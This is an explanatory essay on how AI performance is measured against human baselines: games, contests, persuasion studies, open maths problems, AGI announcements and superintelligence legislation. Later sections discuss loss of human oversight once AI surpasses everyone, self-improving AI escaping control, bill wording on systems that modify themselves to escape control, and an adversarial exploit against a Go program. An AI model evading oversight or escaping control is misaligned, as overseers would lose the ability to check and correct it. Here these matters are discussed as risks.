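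In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That is accurate if parity means the median of those who finished and the test uses the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize adds that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and that it said at launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many real problems. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire. A system that couldn't learn games that ordinary people can learn would fall short of that definition, but learning 55 of them leaves most human skills untested.

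## Comparing AI with the best people

No tester of ARC-AGI-3 played enough of the games to have a total score, so the benchmark can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would beat the best individual. An open contest is better suited to that question. A random sample of 1,000 adults would almost certainly not include a chess grandmaster, because the world has only about 2,000 of them. Nearly all the players in a top tournament are grandmasters, since strong players enter for the money and titles, and organisers reserve places for those with the best records. A system that beats the winner has beaten someone who finished ahead of the other likely candidates for best player, which is much harder than beating thousands of people chosen at random.

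Contests can compare AI with the best people only when those people can enter and want to. Many contests admit only school or university students, and some attract few of the leading people in their field. Contests also miss people who would have been champions but never took up the game. That matters less, because the every-individual threshold is about what people can do, not what they might have learned.

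### Chess ratings

Chess has unusually good records because its players have Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed to predict results. If a player has rating *R* and the opponent has rating *Q*, the player's expected score is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10<sup>(*Q*−*R*)/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game the player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual result and *K* is a constant. With a *K* of 10, which applies to top players, beating an equal opponent adds five points.

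AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a human range from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest rating on record, which belongs to Magnus Carlsen. Rating lists for chess programs put the strongest, Stockfish, at roughly 3,600. The gap is 718 points, so Carlsen's expected score at his peak would be

1/(1 + 10<sup>718/400</sup>) ≈ 0.016.

Over 100 games he would get about 1.6 points, for example from three draws and 97 losses.

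Stockfish's rating is approximate because programs earn their ratings against each other and rarely play people. If it is off by up to 100 rating points, Carlsen would score between 0.9 and 2.8 points in 100 games, so the best program would still be far beyond the every-individual threshold. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* concludes from comparisons like this that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

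An Elo rating has no maximum, unlike a score on a test with a fixed list of questions, so it can show how far ahead the leader is. But AI Impacts thinks the human record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them.

### Programming, mathematics and forecasting

Recent contests in other fields have produced less clear results. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three students share one computer and have five hours to solve a set of problems. In the 2025 world finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best student team solved 11. A good team is a higher standard than any one of its members, but only students can take part, so many of the world's best programmers were absent. Because the system solved every problem, its score also doesn't show how hard the problems would have to be before it failed.

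The Japanese site AtCoder runs programming contests in which entrants find the best solution they can to a problem too large to solve perfectly, so the scores have no practical ceiling. At its finals in July 2025, 12 top-ranked programmers had ten hours to work on one such problem. An OpenAI system beat 11 of them but lost to Przemysław Dębiak, so it fell one person short of the every-individual threshold. That December, an AI agent from Sakana AI came first in one of AtCoder's regular contests, ahead of about 800 people. Anyone can enter those contests, but the strongest programmers don't enter every time. Both results are about a year old, and the leading models have improved a great deal since.

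In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Both scored 35 out of 42, the lowest score that earned a gold medal, and some pupils did better. "Near-parity", the term used in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, is therefore more accurate than the description in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which says the systems matched the world's best high-school students. In 2026, companies reported perfect scores for their systems, but 7 of the 666 pupils also had perfect scores.

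A perfect score meets the every-individual threshold among those pupils, but seven of them matched the machines' perfect scores, so no system could have beaten them on that exam. The field also leaves out many strong candidates, because each country can send only six pupils and professional mathematicians can't enter.

An AI system has also won one of the seasonal cups run by Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. Forecasters who are no better than their rivals can win a cup through luck, because a bold estimate scores very well if the event happens. If a system and the 19 best human entrants were all equally good, and nobody else had a chance, the system would win one cup in 20 on average. Several wins in a row would be much stronger evidence that the system was better than all the human entrants.

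### Persuasion against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against strong human opponents. The researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

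Each persuader argued for an assigned position on a policy issue in text conversations with members of the British public, who rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion as the change in agreement compared with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political. They tested several AI models and combined the results.

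| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard, since they chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second round, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

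An AI that beats the average debater could still lose to an exceptional one, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's persuasive effect. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's 13.9. However, the method pulls each estimate towards the average for that person's group, because someone with only eight or 18 conversations could look very good or very bad by chance. This adjustment would also make a truly exceptional person look more ordinary. Without it, three people were significantly ahead of the AI at the 5% level, fewer than the about 16 expected by chance if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

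Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that a new person comparable to the tournament's top performers would have a 0.09% chance of being more persuasive than the AI. Britain has about 55 million adults, so its most persuasive tenth would include about 5,000 people more persuasive than the AI. That figure depends on an assumed normal curve, and researchers can learn least about the far end of the curve from a sample of 87 people. The study is strong evidence that AI is more persuasive than typical experts, but weaker evidence that it is more persuasive than everyone alive.

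Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6 points). It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. A campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down, so the unrestricted result is the right one for predicting who would win votes. The restricted result is better for judging whether AI chooses its arguments more skilfully than the best people do.

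AI's lead was larger when real money was involved. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence and canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The canvassing firm had previously raised money for the same charity.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The comparison covers only typed conversations between strangers, which suit a language model better than people who trained to debate aloud. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

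### Above the average but below the top in creativity

A larger study, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 2026), compared language models with 100,000 people on a test of verbal creativity. Participants list ten words as different in meaning as possible, and software scores the average distance between them. GPT-4 beat the average person. But the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any model, and the top tenth were further ahead.

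If scores follow a normal curve, the average of the top half of people is at the 79th percentile, because the very best people raise it. A model just below that average would still beat more than three-quarters of people, so scoring below it doesn't mean that half of people beat the model. The average of the top tenth is at about the 96th percentile.

The models in the study came out in 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show where current models would rank. A new record on this test would also be weak evidence of creativity in general, because the score depends only on the distance between words. A simple program that searched a dictionary for ten distant words could probably beat everyone.

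### Problems that nobody has solved

A machine that solves an unsolved problem has done something no individual had managed, so researchers can compare it with the best people without recruiting a human sample.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) made a benchmark of this kind from questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these questions, selected 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He chose ones that seemed especially difficult and interesting, and whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which software can check every step.

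Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. Astra disproved a conjecture about infinite networks for $218 and proved one about the prime factors of sums for $247. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, raised its total to 5, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000. One of the extra solutions disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931.

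A score of 3% is low for an exam, but it is above the human starting score, which was 0% because Bloom left out every problem that someone had already solved. His catalogue also contains 565 solved problems, and a test that included them would give mathematicians credit for decades of work. The set can therefore show that AI sometimes goes beyond what people have done, but not that it is better at mathematics overall.

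The requirement for a Lean proof probably lowers the AI scores, because a model could find the right argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem for which an OpenAI model produced an 18-page solution. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove a known result that was missing from Lean's library.

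The benchmark's human score soon rose above zero, and the number of open problems fell. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. That count includes solutions by both people and AI, but many came from one batch of proofs that OpenAI released that month.

### When few people have tried

A problem can remain open for decades because it is very hard or because hardly anyone has worked on it. The mathematician Terence Tao makes this point in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, warning that many of the easier Erdős problems have never been studied seriously. Some problems listed as open turned out to have published solutions already.

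An AI's solution to a problem is far more impressive when many good mathematicians have tried the problem and failed. Suppose *n* equally able mathematicians try it independently and all fail. The 95% bound for a system that beats everyone in a sample also applies to each mathematician's chance of success. After three failures, that chance could still be as high as 63%, so the next competent person might well solve the problem. After 300 failures, it is at most 1%.

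Early successes were mostly on the easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026), which reported success rates of 1–2% in a database of AI attempts. Bloom's selection partly answers this objection, because most of his 68 problems have received a lot of attention. He also names three earlier AI solutions to famous Erdős problems that had been the subject of many papers.

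*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's much broader October release, which contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave its model. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is roughly 6% of those attempted. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues note that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

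Many people had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann made in 1859, so a lack of attempts does not explain why it remained unproved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with the company's Claude model. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the 17-million-line proof a day later.

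This was joint work, so it doesn't show that Claude alone can do what no person could. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that involved some mathematics he hadn't fully mastered. No human yet fully understands the proof. A separate study by people claimed a proof on the same day, and if it holds up, people were able to solve the problem too.

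djbinder describes the leading systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. That is fair if it means that they now solve important problems that had defeated everyone, and do so often. It would be wrong to infer that they can solve any given open problem, since OpenAI's model failed on most of the 4,000. Solving is also only part of research. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems, and their benchmark doesn't test whether a system can ask good ones.

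### From most people to everyone

AI may pass most people long before it passes the best person, or only shortly before. AI Impacts has measured how long AI took to cross the human range in several tasks, including Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), the strategy video game StarCraft (*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020), and image classification, in which a system has to name what a photograph shows (AI Impacts, 2020).

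| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Image classification | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

The endpoints differ between tasks. The upper endpoint for StarCraft is a high professional, who isn't necessarily the best player, and for image recognition it is a trained person, who can be far from the best. Beginner level is also different from the level at which AI matches most people. For chess the two are close if the population is all adults, since most adults play badly or not at all. By that measure, programs spent most of those 49 years better than most people but worse than the best.

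The delay is shorter for a stronger population. If chess programs had improved at a constant rate, they would have gained about 42 Elo points a year. They would have needed about 28 years to reach 2,882 from 1,700, an assumed median for tournament players, but only nine from 2,500, the rating required for the grandmaster title.

Data for other tasks are hard to find. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project, set out to measure how long AI took to go from the worst human performance to the average, and from the average to superhuman. It changed direction partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so nobody knew when those programs had passed ordinary people.

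#### The argument that the human range is narrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has argued that an AI could advance very quickly from the level of the least able person to that of the most able. He places the "village idiot" and Einstein almost next to each other on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and chimpanzees, with a great deal of room above both people. People tend to imagine a much shorter scale, with these two at its ends.

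His reason is partly biological. All healthy people have brains with the same basic design. A complicated mechanism needs many genes that work together. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes each generation, so the mechanism can survive only if nearly everyone has all the genes it needs. So people can differ in small adjustments but not in whole mechanisms. An AI that advanced steadily along the longer scale would spend a long time below every human, then pass all of them quickly.

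The blogger Scott Alexander found this argument very convincing when he first heard it and repeated it in an introduction to superintelligence. In *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse*, he weighs it against evidence from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst players to beating the best. Go programs also improved fairly gradually until DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world's leading players, made a large jump.

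#### Width and speed

The chess record is good evidence against a rule that AI always crosses the human range quickly. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about brains, because the best chess players differ from beginners in training as well as talent. If everyone had studied chess for ten years, the range would be narrower and programs would have crossed it in less time. But the wider range is the relevant one for predicting the delay between the majority threshold and the every-individual threshold, because employers, opponents and patients deal with both trained and untrained people.

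The time AI takes to cross a range is the width of the range divided by the speed of progress. A short crossing can therefore come from a narrow range, fast progress or both. If chess programs had gained 420 Elo points a year instead of 42, they would have crossed the human range in about five years, but the gap in skill between a beginner and Carlsen would have been just as wide.

AI has recently crossed the range of human ability much faster than it did in chess and Go. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, though the harness accounts for part of the rise. In mathematics, AI went from the level of very good school pupils in July 2025 to a joint proof of the Riemann hypothesis 16 months later. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's trend line implies that AI takes nearly five years to go from the level of the average human to that of the top performer, a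 tenth of the time that chess programs took. More money, faster computers and better training methods could explain much of this speed-up without any change in how widely people's abilities differ.

The human range in persuasion may be narrow. The highest estimate for any individual in Hackenburg and colleagues' study was only 5.2 points above the average for random members of the public, and the AI was another 4.0 points above that. In chess, by contrast, Stockfish's lead over Carlsen is only about a third of Carlsen's lead over a beginner. The persuasion estimates probably understate how much people differ, because they were adjusted towards group averages. But if they are roughly right, a system that had just passed the average person would need only a fairly small improvement to pass almost everyone.

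Progress also depends on how easily a system can practise. A chess game produces a result within minutes, and Lean can check a proof without a human judge. Someone who manages a company or treats a chronic illness may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, so AI could improve more slowly at such work even if the best people were only slightly better than the rest. Results can differ widely even within one field. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems with known answers, but very few of Bloom's selection.

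## Why each threshold is argued to matter

Chess programs took decades to go from beating most people to beating the best. If other abilities develop like that, it matters which threshold people watch for, and the right one depends on what they want to know. An accounting firm deciding whom to hire has reason to care about a different threshold than a government worried about losing control of AI.

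### Matching an ordinary adult

The case for the majority threshold rests on how people judge one another. Most adults can't prove theorems or compose symphonies, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. A machine that does about as well as most adults across the same range of tasks should therefore count as generally intelligent too.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). The four work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, and spent a year debating the question, according to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego. They assume that humans have general intelligence, and add that it comes in degrees. They set aside the view that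 nobody has it, because they consider it too remote from most discussion of AI.

This reasoning supports a lower bar than the majority threshold. People at the 20th percentile are generally intelligent too, so if matching a generally intelligent person is enough, a system only has to match them. The median is a convenient but arbitrary place to draw the line. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* makes the same point about danger. It expresses doubt that risk jumps when an AI becomes smarter than half of humanity, any more than it would at an IQ of 95 or 126.

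The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that success on benchmarks doesn't entail general intelligence, because a benchmark measures particular abilities under controlled conditions. This is a serious problem for any argument that equal scores show equal intelligence. When a person passes a law exam, we can safely assume she has many abilities the exam didn't test, such as remembering tomorrow what she learned today. We can't assume the same of a machine, because GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI, similarly complains to Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, instead of needing the whole internet.

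Chen and colleagues accuse some sceptics of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism", because these sceptics predict failure just beyond whatever machines can currently do. The charge is fair against anyone who thinks of a new requirement after each success, but it doesn't apply to people who name their requirements in advance. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage did this when they listed ten tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

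People can lack a whole mental ability and still be intelligent. Someone who can no longer form lasting memories after a brain injury can still reason and hold a conversation. So a weak memory doesn't rule out general intelligence in a machine, though it would make most jobs very difficult, as it does for the patient.

### Replacing a typical worker

Employers have a more practical reason to care about the majority threshold. A company can manage without the world's best accountants, so a system becomes a competitor for the work when it matches a typical one. The reference population here is people who do the job, not all adults. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* cites the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's broader view, from 2005, that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid for.

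However, a job is more than a collection of separate tasks. Suppose a piece of work has 20 steps and one mistake spoils the result. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the work correctly only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 82% of the time. People make mistakes too, but a competent worker notices many of them before they do damage, and a test that scores each step separately does not measure this.

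Unreliable systems can still be worth using if someone can check their work cheaply. Suppose a person charges $30 for a task. An AI attempt costs $2, checking it costs $5, and if it is wrong, the person does the task. With a success rate of 80%, the average cost is $2 + $5 + 0.2 × $30, or $13. The employer saves money as long as the AI succeeds more than 23% of the time. But if checking costs $25, because the checker has to repeat most of the work, the AI must succeed more than 90% of the time. So a system could take over one job but not be worth using in another where it is equally accurate.

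Speed and price can matter more than whether the machine is better than a person. Ben Goertzel told Musser that he could do anything GPT-6 Astra does, but Astra is faster, so he gets more done. Price can also be a reason to prefer people, since Astra cost far more per game than a human tester on ARC-AGI-3.

An AI can reduce the number of people employers need without doing a whole job. If it does 80% of the work of ten people, two people could do the rest, provided the company can divide the remaining work between them and the total amount of work hasn't grown. An AI therefore doesn't have to match a typical worker at everything to replace people, and matching one is sufficient only if the AI is cheap enough.

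### Matching trained specialists

In many fields, a system that only matches the typical adult is worth very little, because the typical adult can't do the work, such as reading an X-ray or designing a bridge. People who expect AI to transform the economy therefore tend to focus on the expert threshold, since much of the most valuable work requires years of training.

The argument is similar for dangerous knowledge. Suppose that one person in a million would like to cause a mass-casualty attack and one in 100,000 has the necessary training, and that the two are unrelated. Out of eight billion people, 8,000 have the wish, but the expected number who also have the training is less than one. If everyone had access to a system that fully replaced the training, that number would rise to 8,000. The figures are invented, but they show why an expert-level system could be dangerous even if it knew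 nothing that experts don't already know. A system at the level of the median adult would not increase the number, because it could not replace the training.

Training is rarely the only obstacle. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. A model that does as well as specialists on written questions may provide none of these, so the figure of 8,000 is far too high as a forecast.

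A system may also be dangerous before it matches the experts. Suppose experts succeed at some harmful task 60% of the time and beginners 1% of the time. If a system raises the beginners' rate to 10%, they are still far below the expert baseline, but each is ten times as likely to succeed as before, and there are many more beginners than experts. An expert baseline can therefore give a late warning. Comparing beginners who use the AI with beginners who work without it would give an earlier one.

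Marcus has a different objection, which is that definitions equating AGI with doing a large share of economically useful work replace a question about cognition with one about economics. That is a good reason not to call such a system "generally intelligent", but a hospital or a security agency can make its decision without knowing whether the term applies.

### When nobody can do better

As long as at least one person is better than a system at a task, that person can check its work by doing the task and comparing results. Once the system is better than everyone, this check stops working, because when the results differ, the person is more likely to be wrong. This is the main safety argument for watching the every-individual threshold.

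Checking is often much easier than doing, though. Finding the prime factors of a 600-digit number can be beyond any computer, but a laptop can check a proposed answer by multiplying the factors together. Similarly, software can confirm every step of a formally written mathematical proof even if no human fully understands it.

Few kinds of work are so easy to check. No program can confirm that a pension reform is wise, and the result may not be clear for 30 years. To find a flaw hidden in a large piece of software, a reviewer may need to be more skilled than whoever hid it. Even in mathematics, proof-checking software confirms only that the proof establishes a formal statement, and a person has to judge whether that statement means what it should.

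A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still be useful. Suppose a system answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 99% right, a reviewer working alone gets 95% right, and their mistakes are independent. The reviewer would disagree with 95 of the system's 100 wrong answers, but also with 495 of its correct ones. Because the reviewer is wrong in about five out of six disagreements, settling them requires a further test, such as an experiment. Independence is also a poor assumption if the reviewer learned the subject from the same system, and a reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the system won't catch them.

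Once a system passes the every-individual threshold, nobody can check its work by redoing it, but most users, including many organisations, will have lost that ability long before. Patients already can't check a specialist's diagnosis by making their own. A company can use only the reviewers it can hire, so its safety depends on whether the system has surpassed those people.

The second argument for this threshold is that AI that matches the best researchers could speed up AI research. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a possible path to superintelligence with milestones defined against the best people. A "superhuman coder" can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, faster and more cheaply. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the same for the whole job of the best human AI researcher, and is cheap enough to run in many copies.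 The last milestone is a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. *AI 2027* estimates that the superhuman coder would make progress in AI algorithms about five times as fast, and the superhuman AI researcher about 25 times as fast.

Comparing AI with the best researchers makes sense if a few people with excellent judgement about which experiments to run account for much of the progress. A thousand average researchers would then be a poor substitute for them. But some parts of research take time no matter who does them, such as waiting for a large model to train. If AI made 80% of the work 100 times as fast and left the other 20% unchanged, research as a whole would be less than five times as fast. A 25-fold increase is possible only if the parts that AI can't shorten take up less than 4% of the original time. Better judgement could also reduce the number of experiments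 needed, so the disagreement is largely about how many it can save.

By the same calculation, research can speed up well before AI matches the best researchers. An assistant that halved the time spent on three-quarters of the work would make the research as a whole 60% faster, even if it had no original ideas.

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets its bar at outperforming all humans mainly because of what could follow. Its introduction lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of control to human extinction, and notes that leading companies have made such systems their stated goal. According to *Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia article, proposals of this kind go back to warnings from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that a self-improving AI could quickly move beyond human oversight. If a system is better than all humans at essentially everything,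 nobody could take over its work or reliably correct it. The high bar also has a political advantage, because people who like the innovative AI tools that the letter praises can sign it without calling for a ban on those tools.

### People as a group

All of these arguments compare a machine with individuals, which a February 2026 article in The Conversation calls a category error. Every scientist relies on shared methods, criticism from colleagues and a language developed over thousands of years. Diverse, well-coordinated groups can also outperform their most capable members. Outscoring every physicist on physics exams is therefore not the same as outperforming the many thousands of physicists who work together and correct each other's errors.

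The article is right that humanity's combined abilities are the relevant comparison for some questions, such as whether AI could replace a scientific field or overpower a government. The performance of individuals is little help in answering them. But it is the wrong comparison for a student who wants a tutor, or for a translator whose clients are considering a machine, because neither the student nor the clients have humanity's combined abilities available as an alternative.

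The Conversation also claims that AI systems process information in isolation and don't cooperate. This part of the argument is weak, because companies can run thousands of copies of a model at once and have them divide up a task, exchange messages and criticise each other's work. If people should be assessed as groups, so should machines. Groups of either can be much stronger than their members. For example, if a single copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and software can recognise a correct solution, 300 copies working independently have about a 95% chance of solving it.

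However, the attempts are usually not independent. Akben and colleagues' crowds of GPT-4o runs did worse than crowds of people because the runs kept repeating the same mistakes. The Conversation notes that about 80% of online content is in ten languages, although people speak more than 7,000, so even models from different companies learn from much the same material. Copies of one model have some advantages over a human organisation, since they all have the best copy's knowledge and none leaves for another job. Measuring how far these advantages outweigh the lack of variety would require experiments that compare groups of AIs with groups of people, but most human baselines come from people working alone.

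### Doing without a human threshold

Some people think all human thresholds are the wrong thing to measure. Because AI abilities are uneven, a system may become very useful or dangerous long before it matches people in its weakest area. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* observes that an AI doesn't need to be a great composer or art historian to be dangerous.

A system can also make up for a weakness with a strength. Early chess programs beat grandmasters who judged positions better, by examining far more moves. An AI system doing research might similarly succeed with mediocre ideas by testing thousands of them. Its score for "research judgement" would then be lower than most researchers' scores, even while it outperformed them.

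A system can pass the every-individual threshold in normal play and still lose to an ordinary player who knows its flaw. Go programs had been beating world champions for years when, in 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest. He surrounded its stones in a way it failed to recognise, using a plan that another computer program had discovered by searching for weaknesses. Such a flaw matters a great deal if the task is guarding a computer network.

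*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* rejects human thresholds for a different reason, arguing that people are specialists in what their ancestors needed to survive. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy to us and chess feels hard, but chess was much easier for computers. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that the human brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real people have too little of these to handle more than a tiny share of all possible problems.

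Both sides can be right, because one describes what a brain could do without limits and the other describes what people do within them. The paper's more useful claim is that AI doesn't have to be general to be valuable. It predicts that systems too costly or unreliable for a particular field will lose out to ones designed for it. But its alternative goal is a system that can learn to "exceed humans" at anything important that people do. That goal is also a human threshold, and it doesn't specify which humans the system has to exceed.

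Comparisons with people are hard to avoid altogether. Even asking whether a system can do something specific, such as design a weapon, run a company or automate research, usually involves one. A commenter on the *Taboo* post recommends a threshold of this kind, which the writer Holden Karnofsky calls PASTA, meaning AI that can automate scientific and technological advancement. A system that helps to design a weapon is worrying only if it helps more than a search engine or a textbook would, so evaluators still need to know who is using it and what that person could do without it. The advantage of asking about a specific task is that evaluators have to state both.

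### Announcing AGI without a threshold

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, test or standard of evidence.

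The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, responded by comparing Astra's results with tests proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, and Nilsson's employment test. Another is the coffee test, associated with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The Society found no generally accepted test for AGI, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities these tests require. For the imitation game, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

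It also lists scores that OpenAI reported, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. These scores show that Astra is capable in many areas, but without a human baseline they don't show which people it matches. Only ARC-AGI-3 on the list has such a baseline, because ARC Prize tested people on the same games. ARC Prize's results support Brockman and Huang if they meant that Astra is better than most people at learning unfamiliar games, but the two men had no comparable evidence if they meant that it can do any job or make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

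Within days, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and that Astra formalised and verified it. Crediting Astra with the proof would be like crediting one person with everything in the human pool.

### "Superintelligence" in law and contracts

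On 29 September, Donald Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". He had complained earlier that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the meaning artificial intelligence already has in federal law.

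Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. The definition doesn't compare the system with people. An email spam filter meets this definition, so it counts as a super intelligence under the order.

The order also required the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the White House doesn't have to publish the proposal and that only Congress can change the statute. Trump has since said that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission will soon make the term mandatory, but IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reports that he didn't say for whom.

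Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day he signed the order. Despite the accord's name, the commitments Arnold & Porter describes don't depend on whether a system has passed any human level. They are for every company that trains and deploys frontier models, the most advanced ones. Signatories promise to monitor capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee oversee the controls. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't specify a single method of testing.

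Two bills in Congress would define superintelligence by comparison with people, but neither has become law. One, a 2025 Senate bill summarised in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, would set up a federal testing programme. The other, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, was announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced three weeks later with different wording.

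| Text | Comparison with people | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on "Super Intelligence" | None | Predicts, recommends or decides for human-set objectives |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Matches or exceeds human performance across most domains | Also works autonomously for long periods and could modify itself to escape control |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as announced | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Or could disempower humanity |
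| The same bill, as introduced | Exceeds human performance across most domains | Or could destroy or disempower humanity |

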